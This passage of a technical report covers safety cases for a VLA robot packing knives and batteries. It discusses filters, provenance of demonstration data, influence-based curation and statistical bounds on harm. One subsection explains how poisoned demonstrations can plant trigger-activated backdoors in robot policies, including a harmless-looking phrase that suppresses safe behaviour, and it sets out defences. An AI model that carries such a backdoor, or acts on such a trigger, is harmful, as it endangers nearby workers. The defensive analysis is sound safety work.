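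The proposed remedy is to record operators doing the task by different routes. In one version they curve left or right with nothing in the way, and in the other they go over or around obstacles. The supporting theorem compares distributions of situations by their total variation distance, TV(q, r) = ∫|q(s) − r(s)| ds. Let p₀ be the distribution in the ordinary demonstrations, p₁ the distribution in the new ones, and p_F the distribution that the filtered robot encounters. If

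TV(p₁, p_F) < TV(p₀, p_F),

then any mixture of old and new demonstrations is also closer to p_F than the old ones alone. This follows directly from the triangle inequality. It is a fairly weak result, because nobody can check the condition when collecting the data, and closer coverage doesn't guarantee a particular success rate. The experiments are better evidence. Even with two obstacles at once, or with an unfamiliar obstacle shaped like a gooseneck, the policies with varied training completed at least 55% of trials safely, compared with 0% and 5% for ordinary training.

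Training on varied demonstrations didn't make the filter unnecessary. With the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge trials after training on varied routes and 65% after training on routes around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%.

None of the 240 filtered trials in the main comparison had a collision. That is encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be about 1%, and the obstacles were stationary objects, which are much easier to avoid than hands. The repair company can use the finding to plan its demonstrations, but not to estimate injuries.

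The company might also prefer a simpler filter, which slows the arm along its planned path instead of sending it around the obstacle. Huang and colleagues note that this keeps the robot close to familiar states but can't help when something blocks the path permanently. At the bench, most obstructions are hands, which soon move away, so waiting will usually work.

### Hazards that limits on motion miss

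Stopping the arm protects people from a moving blade, but the arm still holds the knife, which may be pointing at the worker who triggered the stop. The company could fit a gripper with a shield that covers the blade while the robot carries it. Releasing the knife automatically would be worse, because it might fall on someone.

A grip of 100 newtons is below the 140-newton guideline for a hand but could still damage a battery cell. Suppose the battery's maker allows 40 newtons and the heaviest spanner needs 60 to keep it from slipping. No single limit would suit both, so the gripper's controller would have to set the limit according to the object, and the safety argument would again depend on a model recognising things correctly. A separate, weaker gripper for batteries would avoid this.

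A legged robot, such as a humanoid, may fall when it stops. If detection and collapse together take 2 seconds, a person can walk 3.2 metres before the robot lands. The robot's height adds about 1.7 metres, so the stop would have to trigger while everyone was at least 5 metres away. Nobody could then work beside the robot. A controlled crouch needs less space, but it makes the balance controller part of the safety function, and engineers have to show that the controller works even after the fault that caused the stop. ISO 13855 is little help because it excludes the risks of gravity falls.

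Many semantic hazards involve no forbidden position or force. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, give the example of handing somebody a knife, which a physical filter can't recognise as dangerous. The gripper may be moving slowly, at a permitted distance and with very little force.

### Filters that take constraints in language

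One response to semantic hazards is to let people tell the filter what to avoid. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". It is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a failure is unavoidable. The value of a state s is the smallest margin h that the robot would encounter from then on if it did everything possible to stay safe:

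V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(next state after a)}.

A negative value means failure is already inevitable, even if the robot hasn't touched anything yet. The researchers trained a network to estimate this value for each proposed action. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the filter samples alternatives and chooses the nearest one it scores as safe.

They tested the filter in simulation on 50 scenes per task, with a basic controller that ignored the constraint. When the robot had to move a block past objects it should avoid, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of trials to 46%, but completed tasks fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better when the robot had to pick up three coloured blocks in the right order. It succeeded in 80% of trials, whereas the basic controller always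 started with the wrong block.

The filter did respond to the words. In another test of the block-moving task, the controller drove the arm towards an object named in the sentence or one that wasn't. The arm hit the named object in 26% of trials and touched the other in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, the figures were 52% and 60%, so it hardly distinguished between them. The filter still allowed more than half of the collisions in both the block-moving and wiping tasks, so it can't support a claim about injuries.

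Training this kind of filter also requires a way to label failures, and measured distances don't work for spills or unstable stacks. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models whether images showed a breach of a stated constraint. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but detected only 56.4% of the failures. Several models labelled almost every image as safe.

### Separate guardrails or safer training

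Researchers disagree about whether protection should come from the policy's training or from outside the policy. Kim and colleagues argue that robots in open-ended settings need safety modules separate from the policy. One layer monitors perception, plans and motion. Another rejects unsuitable plans before the robot starts and filters physical commands as it moves. Engineers can test and update these modules independently, and a mistake by the policy can't bypass them. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also call for layered guardrails, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions.

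The case for training is that a policy trained to recognise danger can plan around it, whereas a filter intervenes only at the last moment. *VLA-Stem* (2026) objects that filters become less reliable in complex or changing scenes and can make the policy worse at difficult tasks. The π0.5 results support the second objection.

SafeVLA, the usual reference point for this approach, trains a policy by reinforcement learning with constraints. In general terms, such methods solve

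maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total safety cost] ≤ d,

where d is the permitted average cost. Training usually turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight rises while the cost is too high. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes the kind of plug-in filter that Huang and colleagues used, objects that this makes safety a soft objective, with nothing to enforce it once the robot is running. The limit also applies to an average. If each breach costs 1 and d is 0.01 per kit, a policy that brings a blade too close once in every 100 kits satisfies the constraint.

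Robots that learn by trial and error also make dangerous errors, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that these errors, unlike a chatbot's, have physical consequences. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids those consequences by training inside a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action and how likely a collision is. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses reachability to separate the goals of completing the task and staying safe, so that the policy pursues the task while it is safe and learns to recover when it is close to danger. Across five benchmarks, it reduced safety costs by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.

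A 57% reduction is substantial but far too small for the bench. If the policy brought a moving blade too close to a hand once in 1,000 kits, the same improvement would reduce that to once in about 2,300, while the limit is once in 300,000. Kim and colleagues are therefore right that physical harm needs a separate barrier. Their case is weaker for semantic hazards, because the module that rejects unsuitable plans would also have to be a model, and separating it from the policy doesn't make it better at recognising a swollen battery. If it uses the policy's cameras, a smudged lens could also make both fail.

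The company can use both varied training and a filter, the combination that gave Huang and colleagues their best results. The safety case should rely on the stop circuit to keep moving blades from cutting anyone. Better training and a filter can make the circuit trip less often, which also gives the workers less reason to bypass it.

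## Using demonstration records as evidence

The stop circuit prevents moving blades from reaching hands, but it can't make the robot place a blade edge-down or leave a swollen battery alone. Those behaviours depend on training, and the 5,000 demonstrations are the only part of the training data that the repair company can inspect. Their value as evidence depends on data provenance, the record of who collected each demonstration, where, how and on what robot, and what anyone did to it afterwards.

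### What to record

Every demonstration needs an entry, including those that the company left out of training.

| Record | Example from the packing bench | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and training | Operator 7, who passed the blade-handling course on 5 October | One person's habit of dropping tools from a height |
| Robot and calibration | Serial number, gripper, camera positions, clock offsets | A camera that had slipped out of place |
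| Site and layout | Training room, bins in order C, ceiling lights only | Bins that never changed places |
| Instruction | The exact text that the VLA received | Wording that differs from the buttons' |
| Outcome | Success, after a dropped spanner at 0:48 | A step that operators often get wrong |
| Edits | Four seconds of stillness cut at 1:10 | A missing pause for a colleague's hand |
| Exclusions | Recording 3,112, left out because the operator restarted | Discarded recoveries |
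| Consent | Signed forms from the operator and a worker in view | Video that the company may have to delete later |
| File hash | A short string computed from the file's contents | A file that changed after the audit |

A reviewer can compare hashes to check that the company trained on the audited files, because changing a single pixel of a video produces a completely different hash. Workers' consent also matters to the safety case. If someone withdraws it, the company may have to delete recordings and retrain, and the retrained policy needs new evidence. *HABIT* (2026), a data set of robots working around people, includes a machine-readable file on its limitations, biases and provenance, and its creators describe how they obtained consent.

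Software should fill in as much of the record as possible, because people make mistakes. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a public data set of 76,000 successful demonstrations by 50 people on three continents. The recording software created a new scene number whenever a collector reported moving the robot or the outside cameras. This produced 2,080 numbers for 564 distinct scenes, partly because collectors mislabelled changes or went back to earlier places. An author who counted each number as a distinct scene would have overstated the variety of scenes almost fourfold.

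*Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) also calls for automatic collection. It notes that some settings, such as default parameter values, stay hidden unless somebody extracts them, and that others may be available only when the robot starts up. Its authors knew of no earlier study that had built provenance into robot data sets. Outcomes usually need human judgement, and for these *Curate, Connect, Inquire* (2025) recommends review in several steps and checks on whether annotators agree.

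### What existing data sets disclose

*The Robot Data Factory* (2026) warns that robot data become hard to reuse without records of the sensors, their synchronisation, the task, the embodiment and provenance. Published data sets vary a lot in how much of this they include. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing data sets, while *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes over a million demonstrations that one organisation collected to a common standard. A newer version, AgiBot World 2026, has a dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The last column of the table covers the model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the kind of VLA that the repair company might license.

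| | Open X-Embodiment | DROID | AgiBot World | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors | 34 laboratories | An ID for each demonstration | No operator field on the 2026 card | Not disclosed |
| Robots | 22 embodiments | One design, with camera calibration | One design per version, with camera data | Not disclosed |
| Places | About 300 scenes | A building name for each demonstration | 106 scenes in the 2025 version | Not disclosed |
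| Failures | Depends on the source | About 16,000, labelled unsuccessful | Recoveries, with cause and time | Not disclosed |
| Edits | Conversion to a common format | Instructions added by crowd workers | Idle frames removed | Deduplication, safety and quality filtering |

Pooling made the robot data harder to audit. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the coordinate frames of the source data sets, and actions are recorded as positions for some robots and velocities for others. The same action vector can therefore produce very different movements on different robots. Somebody looking for fast movements towards people would need to know which conventions each source used.

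DROID comes closest to what a safety case needs, but its list of records for each demonstration does not include the operator's training or a file hash. AgiBot World 2026 has optional fields for the cause of an error, whether the robot could recover and when a person intervened. The file that holds review data and the paths to the original recordings is also optional.

People who reuse a data set often edit it further. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a version of DROID that has 74,604 demonstrations, all successful, with rewritten instructions and no significant pauses. The AgiBot World team also started cutting idle frames after a policy trained on early data paused too long before moving.

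Cutting idle frames could be dangerous at the packing bench, even though it makes sense for productivity. When a colleague reaches into the tray, a careful operator holds the robot arm still until the colleague's hand is out. A filter that removes idle frames would delete this pause and join the movements on either side of it. The company should keep every pause that has a person in view, and the record of edits should let a reviewer check that it did.

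Demonstration records might support four claims: that the demonstrations cover the operating domain, that they contain no dangerous behaviour, that they include recoveries, and that nobody has tampered with them.

### Coverage of the operating domain

To measure coverage, the author first has to decide what counts as the same situation. At the bench, it might be a particular combination of kit, bin order, lighting, the way the blades arrived, and whether a hand was in view. Suppose that 150 of the 5,000 demonstrations show a situation that appears in no other demonstration. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next situation will be new:

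n₁ / N = 150 / 5,000 = 3%,

where n₁ is the number of situations seen exactly once and N is the number of demonstrations. To see why this works, take away one demonstration at random. The chance that its situation is missing from the other 4,999 is 150 in 5,000. The next kit that the robot packs is in much the same position as the demonstration you took away.

At 30 kits an hour, 3% is roughly one new situation an hour, or 1,800 a year. Most will be harmless, but the demonstrations covered none of them.

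The estimate assumes the demonstrations are a random sample of the robot's future work, and they usually aren't. If operators record in a training room and choose their own bin layouts, the 3% reflects that room and the operators' habits. DROID's software reduced this bias by picking each task at random from a list. It also occasionally prompted collectors to change the lighting, move a camera, or add and remove objects. The repair company could do the same, using layouts from a few weeks of video of people packing by hand at the real bench.

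Demonstrations from one session also resemble each other. DROID's collectors typically recorded up to 100 in one scene before moving on. If an operator records an odd bin layout 40 times in an afternoon, it counts as familiar in the Good–Turing calculation, although it is closer to a single observation. Repeating the calculation with sessions instead of demonstrations is safer.

The estimate depends even more on how the author defines a situation. It will be zero if the author distinguishes only the four kits, because no situation will appear just once, but close to 100% if the author distinguishes bin positions to the nearest millimetre, because almost every demonstration will be unique. The author should therefore base the definition on the hazard log and fix it before counting.

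Ordinary demonstrations will also miss rare hazards. Suppose one kit in 10,000 involves a swollen battery, so the robot meets about six a year. The chance that 5,000 ordinary demonstrations include none is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%. Operators have to stage such cases, and the author has to leave them out of the Good–Turing count because staged cases don't show how often new situations arise.

### Dangerous behaviour in the demonstrations

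Operators sometimes make dangerous movements, and behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy them. Suppose a reviewer watches 300 demonstrations chosen at random from the 5,000 and finds no unsafe act. If a fraction p of all the demonstrations were unsafe, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the largest fraction that is still reasonably consistent with the audit:

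(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%.

Up to about 50 demonstrations could therefore still be unsafe. This would matter more if they all involved the same hazard than if they were scattered across ordinary packing, where they might not matter. If only 80 demonstrations show a hand in the tray, and the operator kept the blade moving in 50 of them, most of what the policy learned about hands would be wrong. A random audit of 300 would include only about five of those 80. The reviewer should watch every demonstration that shows a hand, a bare blade or a damaged battery before sampling the rest.

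The company could also watch every demonstration. At two minutes each, 5,000 demonstrations come to 167 hours of video, or about a month's work for one person. Sampling makes more sense for a dataset like AgiBot World, whose 2025 version contains almost 3,000 hours.

A reviewer who has spent days watching a robot pack spanners will miss things, so the company should plant some known unsafe clips and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, a clean audit of 300 demonstrations rules out only unsafe fractions above about 1% / 0.8 = 1.25%, or 62 demonstrations. Even a perfect reviewer can't see what the sensors didn't record, such as how hard the gripper squeezed a battery.

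### Recoveries and discarded failures

If operators delete the recording and restart whenever they drop a tool, the remaining data don't show how to recover from a drop. The policy will still drop tools, because its errors compound and take it into states the operators avoided. The company also loses its record of how often each step went wrong, which would have been a good guide to where the robot will have trouble.

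*AgiBot World Colosseo* describes a better practice. When operators made a mistake but still finished the task, the team kept the demonstration and had people annotate why and when the mistake happened. These recoveries make up about 1% of the data, or roughly 10,000 demonstrations. A policy that clones the whole recording also learns to make the mistake, so a developer can use the annotated times to leave out the seconds that led up to it and train on the correction.

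The company should keep records of failed demonstrations, even though they are usually bad examples to imitate. Testers can recreate the conditions that led to each failure, and engineers can use the records to check whether a monitor would have raised an alarm.

The safety case should count recoveries by type. Suppose the company has 60, of which 45 show an operator regrasping a slipped tool, 15 show one straightening a crooked tray, and none show what to do about a blade that lands outside the tray. The records would support a claim that the policy had examples of the first two. For the fallen blade, it would be better to make the robot stop and call a worker than to rely on what it learned from other recoveries.

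Sinha and colleagues warn that poor incentives can lead collectors to sacrifice quality to maximise the volume of data. An operator paid a fixed amount per accepted demonstration loses money by waiting for a colleague's hand to leave the tray, may find it quicker to restart after a fumble than to recover from it, and earns as much for the easiest bin layout as for the hardest. It is better to pay by the hour, let software choose the layout, and include the pay scheme in the provenance record.

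Even well-meaning operators have different habits. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation* reports that these can interfere with policy learning, largely because people make the same movement at different speeds. Correcting for this improved performance by 15%, the same gain as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. With operator IDs, the company can compare operators' speeds and blade distances to find out whether one of them is teaching the robot to move too fast.

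### Tampering, poisoning and backdoors

Someone who can add or alter demonstrations could train the policy to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and then do something harmful. Researchers call this a backdoor, and they call the altered data poisoned. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a small fraction of poisoned demonstrations can be enough to create a backdoor, and the policy's ordinary performance can remain intact. Researchers have used words, everyday objects and the robot's starting pose as triggers. Ordinary trials are poor evidence against a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

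Audits aren't much better. If 25 of the 5,000 demonstrations were poisoned, a random sample of 300 would have about a 79% chance of including at least one. But the reviewer would also have to recognise it, and the survey describes attacks in which every recorded action looks correct.

The company can make tampering harder by hashing each file as soon as the operator finishes recording and storing the hashes where neither operators nor engineers can change them. The training software should reject any file whose hash doesn't match. Hashing protects against changes made after recording, but not against an operator who records bad demonstrations on purpose. To handle that case, the company needs to know who recorded each file, so it can remove one person's files and retrain. It should also hash the finished weights, to confirm that the policy on the robot is the one it tested.

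None of these measures covers the base model. Google DeepMind's card for the on-device VLA describes its training data only as images, text, and robot sensor and action data that developers filtered for duplicates, safety and quality. The card doesn't state how many demonstrations the data included, who recorded them or what the filters removed. A VLA can also inherit a backdoor from the language model it is built on. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a harmless-looking phrase that suppresses safe behaviour whenever it appears in an instruction.

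The bench's four buttons keep out trigger phrases but wouldn't stop a visual trigger. The company should ask its supplier how it screens for poisoning and whether the robot data include knives or batteries. If the supplier won't answer, the safety case should record the gap as an unresolved defeater for any claim that depends on the base model's training. The gap doesn't affect the claim about the protective stop.

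### Tracing behaviour back to demonstrations

Suppose the robot lays a blade edge up in one of its trials, and the company wants to know which demonstrations taught it to. The direct method is to remove a demonstration, retrain and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this 5,000 times. An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. Give demonstration z a tiny extra weight in the training loss. The rate at which some measure f of the policy's behaviour changes with that weight is

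I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

Here θ stands for the trained parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for the policy's loss on the demonstration. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the demonstration pulls the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, so H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resist that pull. The gradient ∇f converts the resulting parameter shift into a change in behaviour. Removing one of n demonstrations changes f by about −I(z)/n.

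Suppose a policy has one parameter, with ∇f = 0.5, H = 2 and ∇ℓ = −4. Then I(z) = −0.5 × ½ × (−4) = 1. If f is the success rate, removing this demonstration from a set of 5,000 would lower it by about 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points.

In most uses of influence functions, f is the error of a single prediction. A robot's success depends on thousands of predictions and on how the world responds to them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore use the policy's expected result over whole trials. Nobody can differentiate the physical world, but they prove that the influence of a demonstration ξ can be calculated from trials:

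I(ξ) = E[ (R(τ)/T) Σ Σ A((s′, a′), (s, a)) ].

R(τ) is +1 if trial τ succeeded and −1 if it failed, and T is the number of steps. The two sums run over every moment (s′, a′) of the trial and every moment (s, a) of the demonstration. A measures how much the demonstrated moment affects the log-probability that the policy gives to the action it took in the trial. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed trials more likely. Developers then remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain the policy.

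The researchers tested CUPID on a real Franka arm, with 120 to 160 demonstrations and 25 evaluation trials per task. In one task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In the demonstrations, operators had slid the bin twice as often as they lifted it. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy slid the bin and failed in every trial, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

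In another task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if a second book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The background colour correlated with the direction of the pull. The original policy often followed the colour and made the upper book fall, succeeding in only 44% of trials. CUPID raised the success rate to 84%. This improvement is close to what the company would want, since it is hard to tell from the training data that a policy relies on an irrelevant cue. With only 25 trials, though, the 95% interval around 84% runs from about 64% to 95%.

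Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, take a simpler approach, QoQ, which needs a few examples of good behaviour instead of a set of scored trials. Let g(m) be the gradient of the log-probability of the action at moment m, scaled to length 1. The score of a training moment is its greatest similarity to any moment v in the good examples:

score(m) = maxᵥ g(v) · g(m).

The score is high if training on m would change the parameters in much the same way as training on good behaviour. QoQ averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages. It leaves out H, which saves a lot of computation.

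The researchers mixed successful and failed demonstrations to test whether QoQ could separate them. In simulation, 99.4% of the moments it kept came from successes. With 60 successful and 40 failed demonstrations of a real arm picking up a banana, the figure was 83.6%. The policy trained on that selection succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative method. QoQ also beat the alternatives on 200 DROID demonstrations from varied places. When the researchers repeated one selection with three random seeds, the rankings had an agreement coefficient of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

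CUPID's main experiments used small policies, and the calculation requires far more computation for a VLA with billions of parameters. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by compressing the gradients and approximating H⁻¹ using only the directions in which the gradients vary most. For 50 simulated tasks, this cut the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. ATHENA also scores each demonstration on how much it helps other tasks as well as its own, so that selection doesn't remove demonstrations one task needs in order to improve another.

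Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on six tasks with real ALOHA arms, using 720 demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 68% of 150 trials when trained on the two-thirds of demonstrations selected by ATHENA, compared with 60% when trained on all of them and 50% when trained on a random two-thirds. The gap between 68% and 60% could plausibly be due to chance. In simulation, using π0 to select and remove the worst 10% of demonstrations raised π0.5's average success rate from 41.3% to 52.5%, which suggests that some demonstrations are bad for more than one model.

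### Good enough for curation but not for assurance

These methods work well for curation (choosing which demonstrations to train on) because a developer only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, and some mistakes do little damage. Agia and colleagues say that ranking is enough for their purpose and that precise estimates of influence would need many more trials. Lee, Min and colleagues call influence calculations "costly and approximate".

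A safety case would need the estimates themselves to be right. QoQ might not be accurate enough to support a claim by the company that no demonstration had taught the robot to lay blades edge up. On the real arm, about one in six of the moments that QoQ kept came from failed attempts to pick up a banana, and those failures were much more obvious than a blade lying the wrong way. The experiments also mostly tested whether the selected data produced better policies. They didn't establish how accurately the methods predict the effect of removing a particular demonstration, which the safety case's author could check by retraining without it.

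Rare events are also a problem, because CUPID can only trace behaviour that occurs in its trials. If the policy breaches the 20-centimetre rule once in 300,000 kits, 25 trials will almost certainly contain no breach. The company could replace success and failure in the formula with the smallest gap between the blade and a dummy hand, which varies from trial to trial. This seems worth trying, but none of these experiments tested it. Xu and colleagues also note that estimates from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining data.

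Curation can make a robot less safe. All three methods were designed to improve task performance, and a demonstration in which the operator waits for a person's hand to move away or refuses to pack a swollen battery may not improve performance at all. In the recycling-bin task, a measure of demonstration quality gave lower scores to the lifting demonstrations because they varied more, although lifting was the only strategy that still worked. The company should keep its safety demonstrations on a protected list that no automatic method can prune, and repeat its safety trials after every round of curation.

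Influence scores are still useful for investigating a bad trial. An engineer could list the 20 demonstrations with the most influence on the misplaced blade, watch them, and perhaps find that Operator 7 lays blades edge up. The company could then remove those demonstrations, retrain and repeat the trials. The new trials would be the evidence for the safety case, so it wouldn't matter that the scores were approximate.

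### Why good data is not evidence of good behaviour

A policy could be dangerous even if the demonstrations cover the operating domain and include plenty of recoveries, two reviewers have watched all of them, and every hash matches. This is because the records describe what the operators did, and many policies fit the same demonstrations. The one the company gets also depends on the base model, the length of training and the random seed.

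In the *HazardArena* experiments, an audit of π0's fine-tuning data would have found only safe tasks, but the policy also carried out dangerous ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed measure of evidence gives a similar result. Suppose 90% of safe policies and 80% of unsafe ones come with records this good. The weight of the records as evidence of safety is then (0.9 − 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06, which is close to zero. These percentages are guesses, but any careful company can produce good records, whether or not its policy is safe.

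Good records are more useful for planning trials. Testers can start with the 150 situations that appear only once, since the policy had the fewest examples of these to learn from. They should also test the recoveries that no operator demonstrated, beginning with a blade that lands outside the tray.

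## Estimating how often the robot will cause harm

Testers can use the demonstration records to decide which situations to check for harm, but they have to run the policy to find out what it does. Suppose the repair company's robot packs 600 kits in trials and nothing harmful happens. How well this result supports the safety case depends on what the testers counted as harmful, how they chose the 600 kits and how low the rate of harm must be.

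### Deciding what to count

Because a robot can complete a kit unsafely, the testers should count harmful events separately from failures to pack. A harmful event is anything that could have sent a worker for medical treatment if the dummy hand had been real or if somebody had closed and stored the finished kit. The company should turn this definition into simple rules before the first trial. A harmful event has occurred if a moving blade touches the dummy hand, the gripper presses harder than the contact limit, a tool lands outside the tray, a battery terminal rests on metal, or a blade lies edge up. Not all of these would injure someone every time, so the count will overstate the harm, which is the safer error in a safety case.

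The trial should also continue after a harmful event. The monitor in *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, checks safety at every step without ending the trial, which keeps the safety result separate from the task result. In bench tests, the stop circuit would normally halt the arm before the testers could see what the policy would have done. They can instead keep people behind a fence, log when the circuit would have tripped, and let the arm continue towards the dummy.

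The company should log the hazard, the force or distance, and the moment it happened, rather than just labelling an event "unsafe". Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

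### Choosing and scoring the trials

Testers who set up the trials themselves tend to put the bins back neatly, and a sampling plan prevents this. The company lists the conditions that vary at the real bench and how often each occurs. A computer then uses these frequencies to randomly choose the kit, bin order, lighting, blade positions and dummy-hand movements for each trial. The plan should also fix the number of trials and the acceptable reasons for discarding one, such as a power cut, because somebody will otherwise be tempted to discard a trial that went badly.

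*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) describes a good procedure for comparing two policies on a real robot. The object placements were drawn in advance, both policies ran on each placement in random order, and the operator did not know which policy was running. Each policy had 50 trials in each of four scenes, and the success rate rose from 46.0% with one policy to 76.5% with the other.

With only one policy to test, blinding matters mostly for the scoring. The people scoring the videos should not know which software version they are watching or what result the company hopes for. Two of them should score each trial separately, since even experts sometimes disagree. In *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled the type and stage of robot failures. They agreed 92% of the time, and a third person settled the rest.

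The trials also need to be independent, or close to it. Suppose the testers pack the 600 kits in 20 sessions of 30 and leave the bins and lights alone within each session. Like demonstrations from one session, these kits resemble each other, so the later ones add less information. A rough correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of trials, m is the number in each session and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same session. With ρ = 0.1, the 600 trials are worth only 600/3.9 ≈ 154. Redrawing the conditions for every kit takes longer but wastes far fewer trials.

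### From harmless trials to a bound

The calculation that bounded the share of unsafe demonstrations also works for trials. Let p be the true chance of a harmful event per kit. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

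p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 kits completed without harm, it gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the probability of harm per kit, with 95% confidence. For the 154 effective trials above, the bound is about 2%.

If the testers see k harmful events, the exact binomial bound (also called the Clopper–Pearson bound) is the value of p at which k or fewer events would happen 5% of the time:

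Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials had an event. When k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes the one above. A computer solves the equation for other values of k. The last column applies the same method to the bench's target of one injury in 6 million kits.

| Harmful events seen | Upper bound after 600 kits | Events a year at that rate | Kits needed to show the target |
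|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 300 | 18 million |
| 1 | 0.79% | about 470 | 28 million |
| 2 | 1.05% | about 630 | 38 million |

Even if the robot completes 600 trials, or 20 hours of packing, without causing harm, it could still cause 300 harmful events a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 600 trials are too few to show that. To show by trials alone that it meets the target, the robot would have to pack 18 million kits without harming anyone, which would take one robot 300 years. The company would probably retrain the policy long before then and have to start the trials again.

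This is why the safety case needs the stop circuit and the inspection of finished kits. With both in place, trials only have to support a much more modest claim about the policy. If inspection catches 99% of badly packed blades, the limit for the policy is one in 3,000 kits, which takes only 9,000 clean trials, or 300 hours of packing, to show. Similarly, for the blade hazard, if 600 clean trials cannot rule out 300 dangerous approaches a year, the stop has to prevent all but one in 1,500 of them to meet the limit of one in 300,000 kits. The company then has to support the figure for the stop with separate evidence.

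### Tests that stop early

Real trials are slow, so testers want to stop once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary significance test, this is a mistake. If they run 50 trials, find no significant difference, and add 20 more before testing again, they are more likely to get the result they want by chance than if they had tested only once.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that accounts for checking the results repeatedly as trials proceed. The tester chooses the maximum number of trials and the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better, say 5%. STEP spreads this 5% over all the planned trials. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the tester checks whether the gap in successes is large enough to stop. In a towel-folding task, the two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of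 50 trials each, and STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials each. When two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each at putting a carrot on a plate, STEP reached no decision. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

A success rate treats a robot that completes 90% of a task the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use graded scores instead. Let r₁ and r₀ be the scores of the new and old policies in the nth pair of trials, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence X starts at 1 and changes by

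Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)],

where ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each result counts. The method sets ξ from earlier results, before the next pair of trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it does. With ξ = 0.5 and a new policy that always scores half a point higher, X grows by a factor of 1.25 each time and passes 20 after 14 pairs.

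On five hardware tasks, this method, N-SCORE, used 286 trials, compared with 376 for STEP and 500 for a test of fixed size. In simulation it used 598 trials instead of 2,000, or 70% fewer. Needing fewer trials would help the company choose between two versions of its policy. The company could use the smallest gap between the blade and the dummy hand as the graded score.

But both methods compare policies and don't certify that harm is rare. A sequential test can reject a dangerous policy after a few harmful events, but it can't approve a safe one early. Each harmless kit multiplies the evidence that the harm rate is below p₀ by at most 1/(1 − p₀). Even if no kit is harmful, the evidence takes about 3/p₀ kits to reach 20, the same number the rule of three requires.

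### Adding simulated trials

A simulator can run thousands of kit-packing trials overnight, but its results are biased by an unknown amount. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real trials to measure the bias and correct for it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to robot arms.

The tester runs n trials both on the real robot and in simulation, with matching objects and positions, and N further trials in simulation only. Let Y be a real score and f the simulated score for the same situation. In the simpler of their two versions, the estimate of the real average is

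μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

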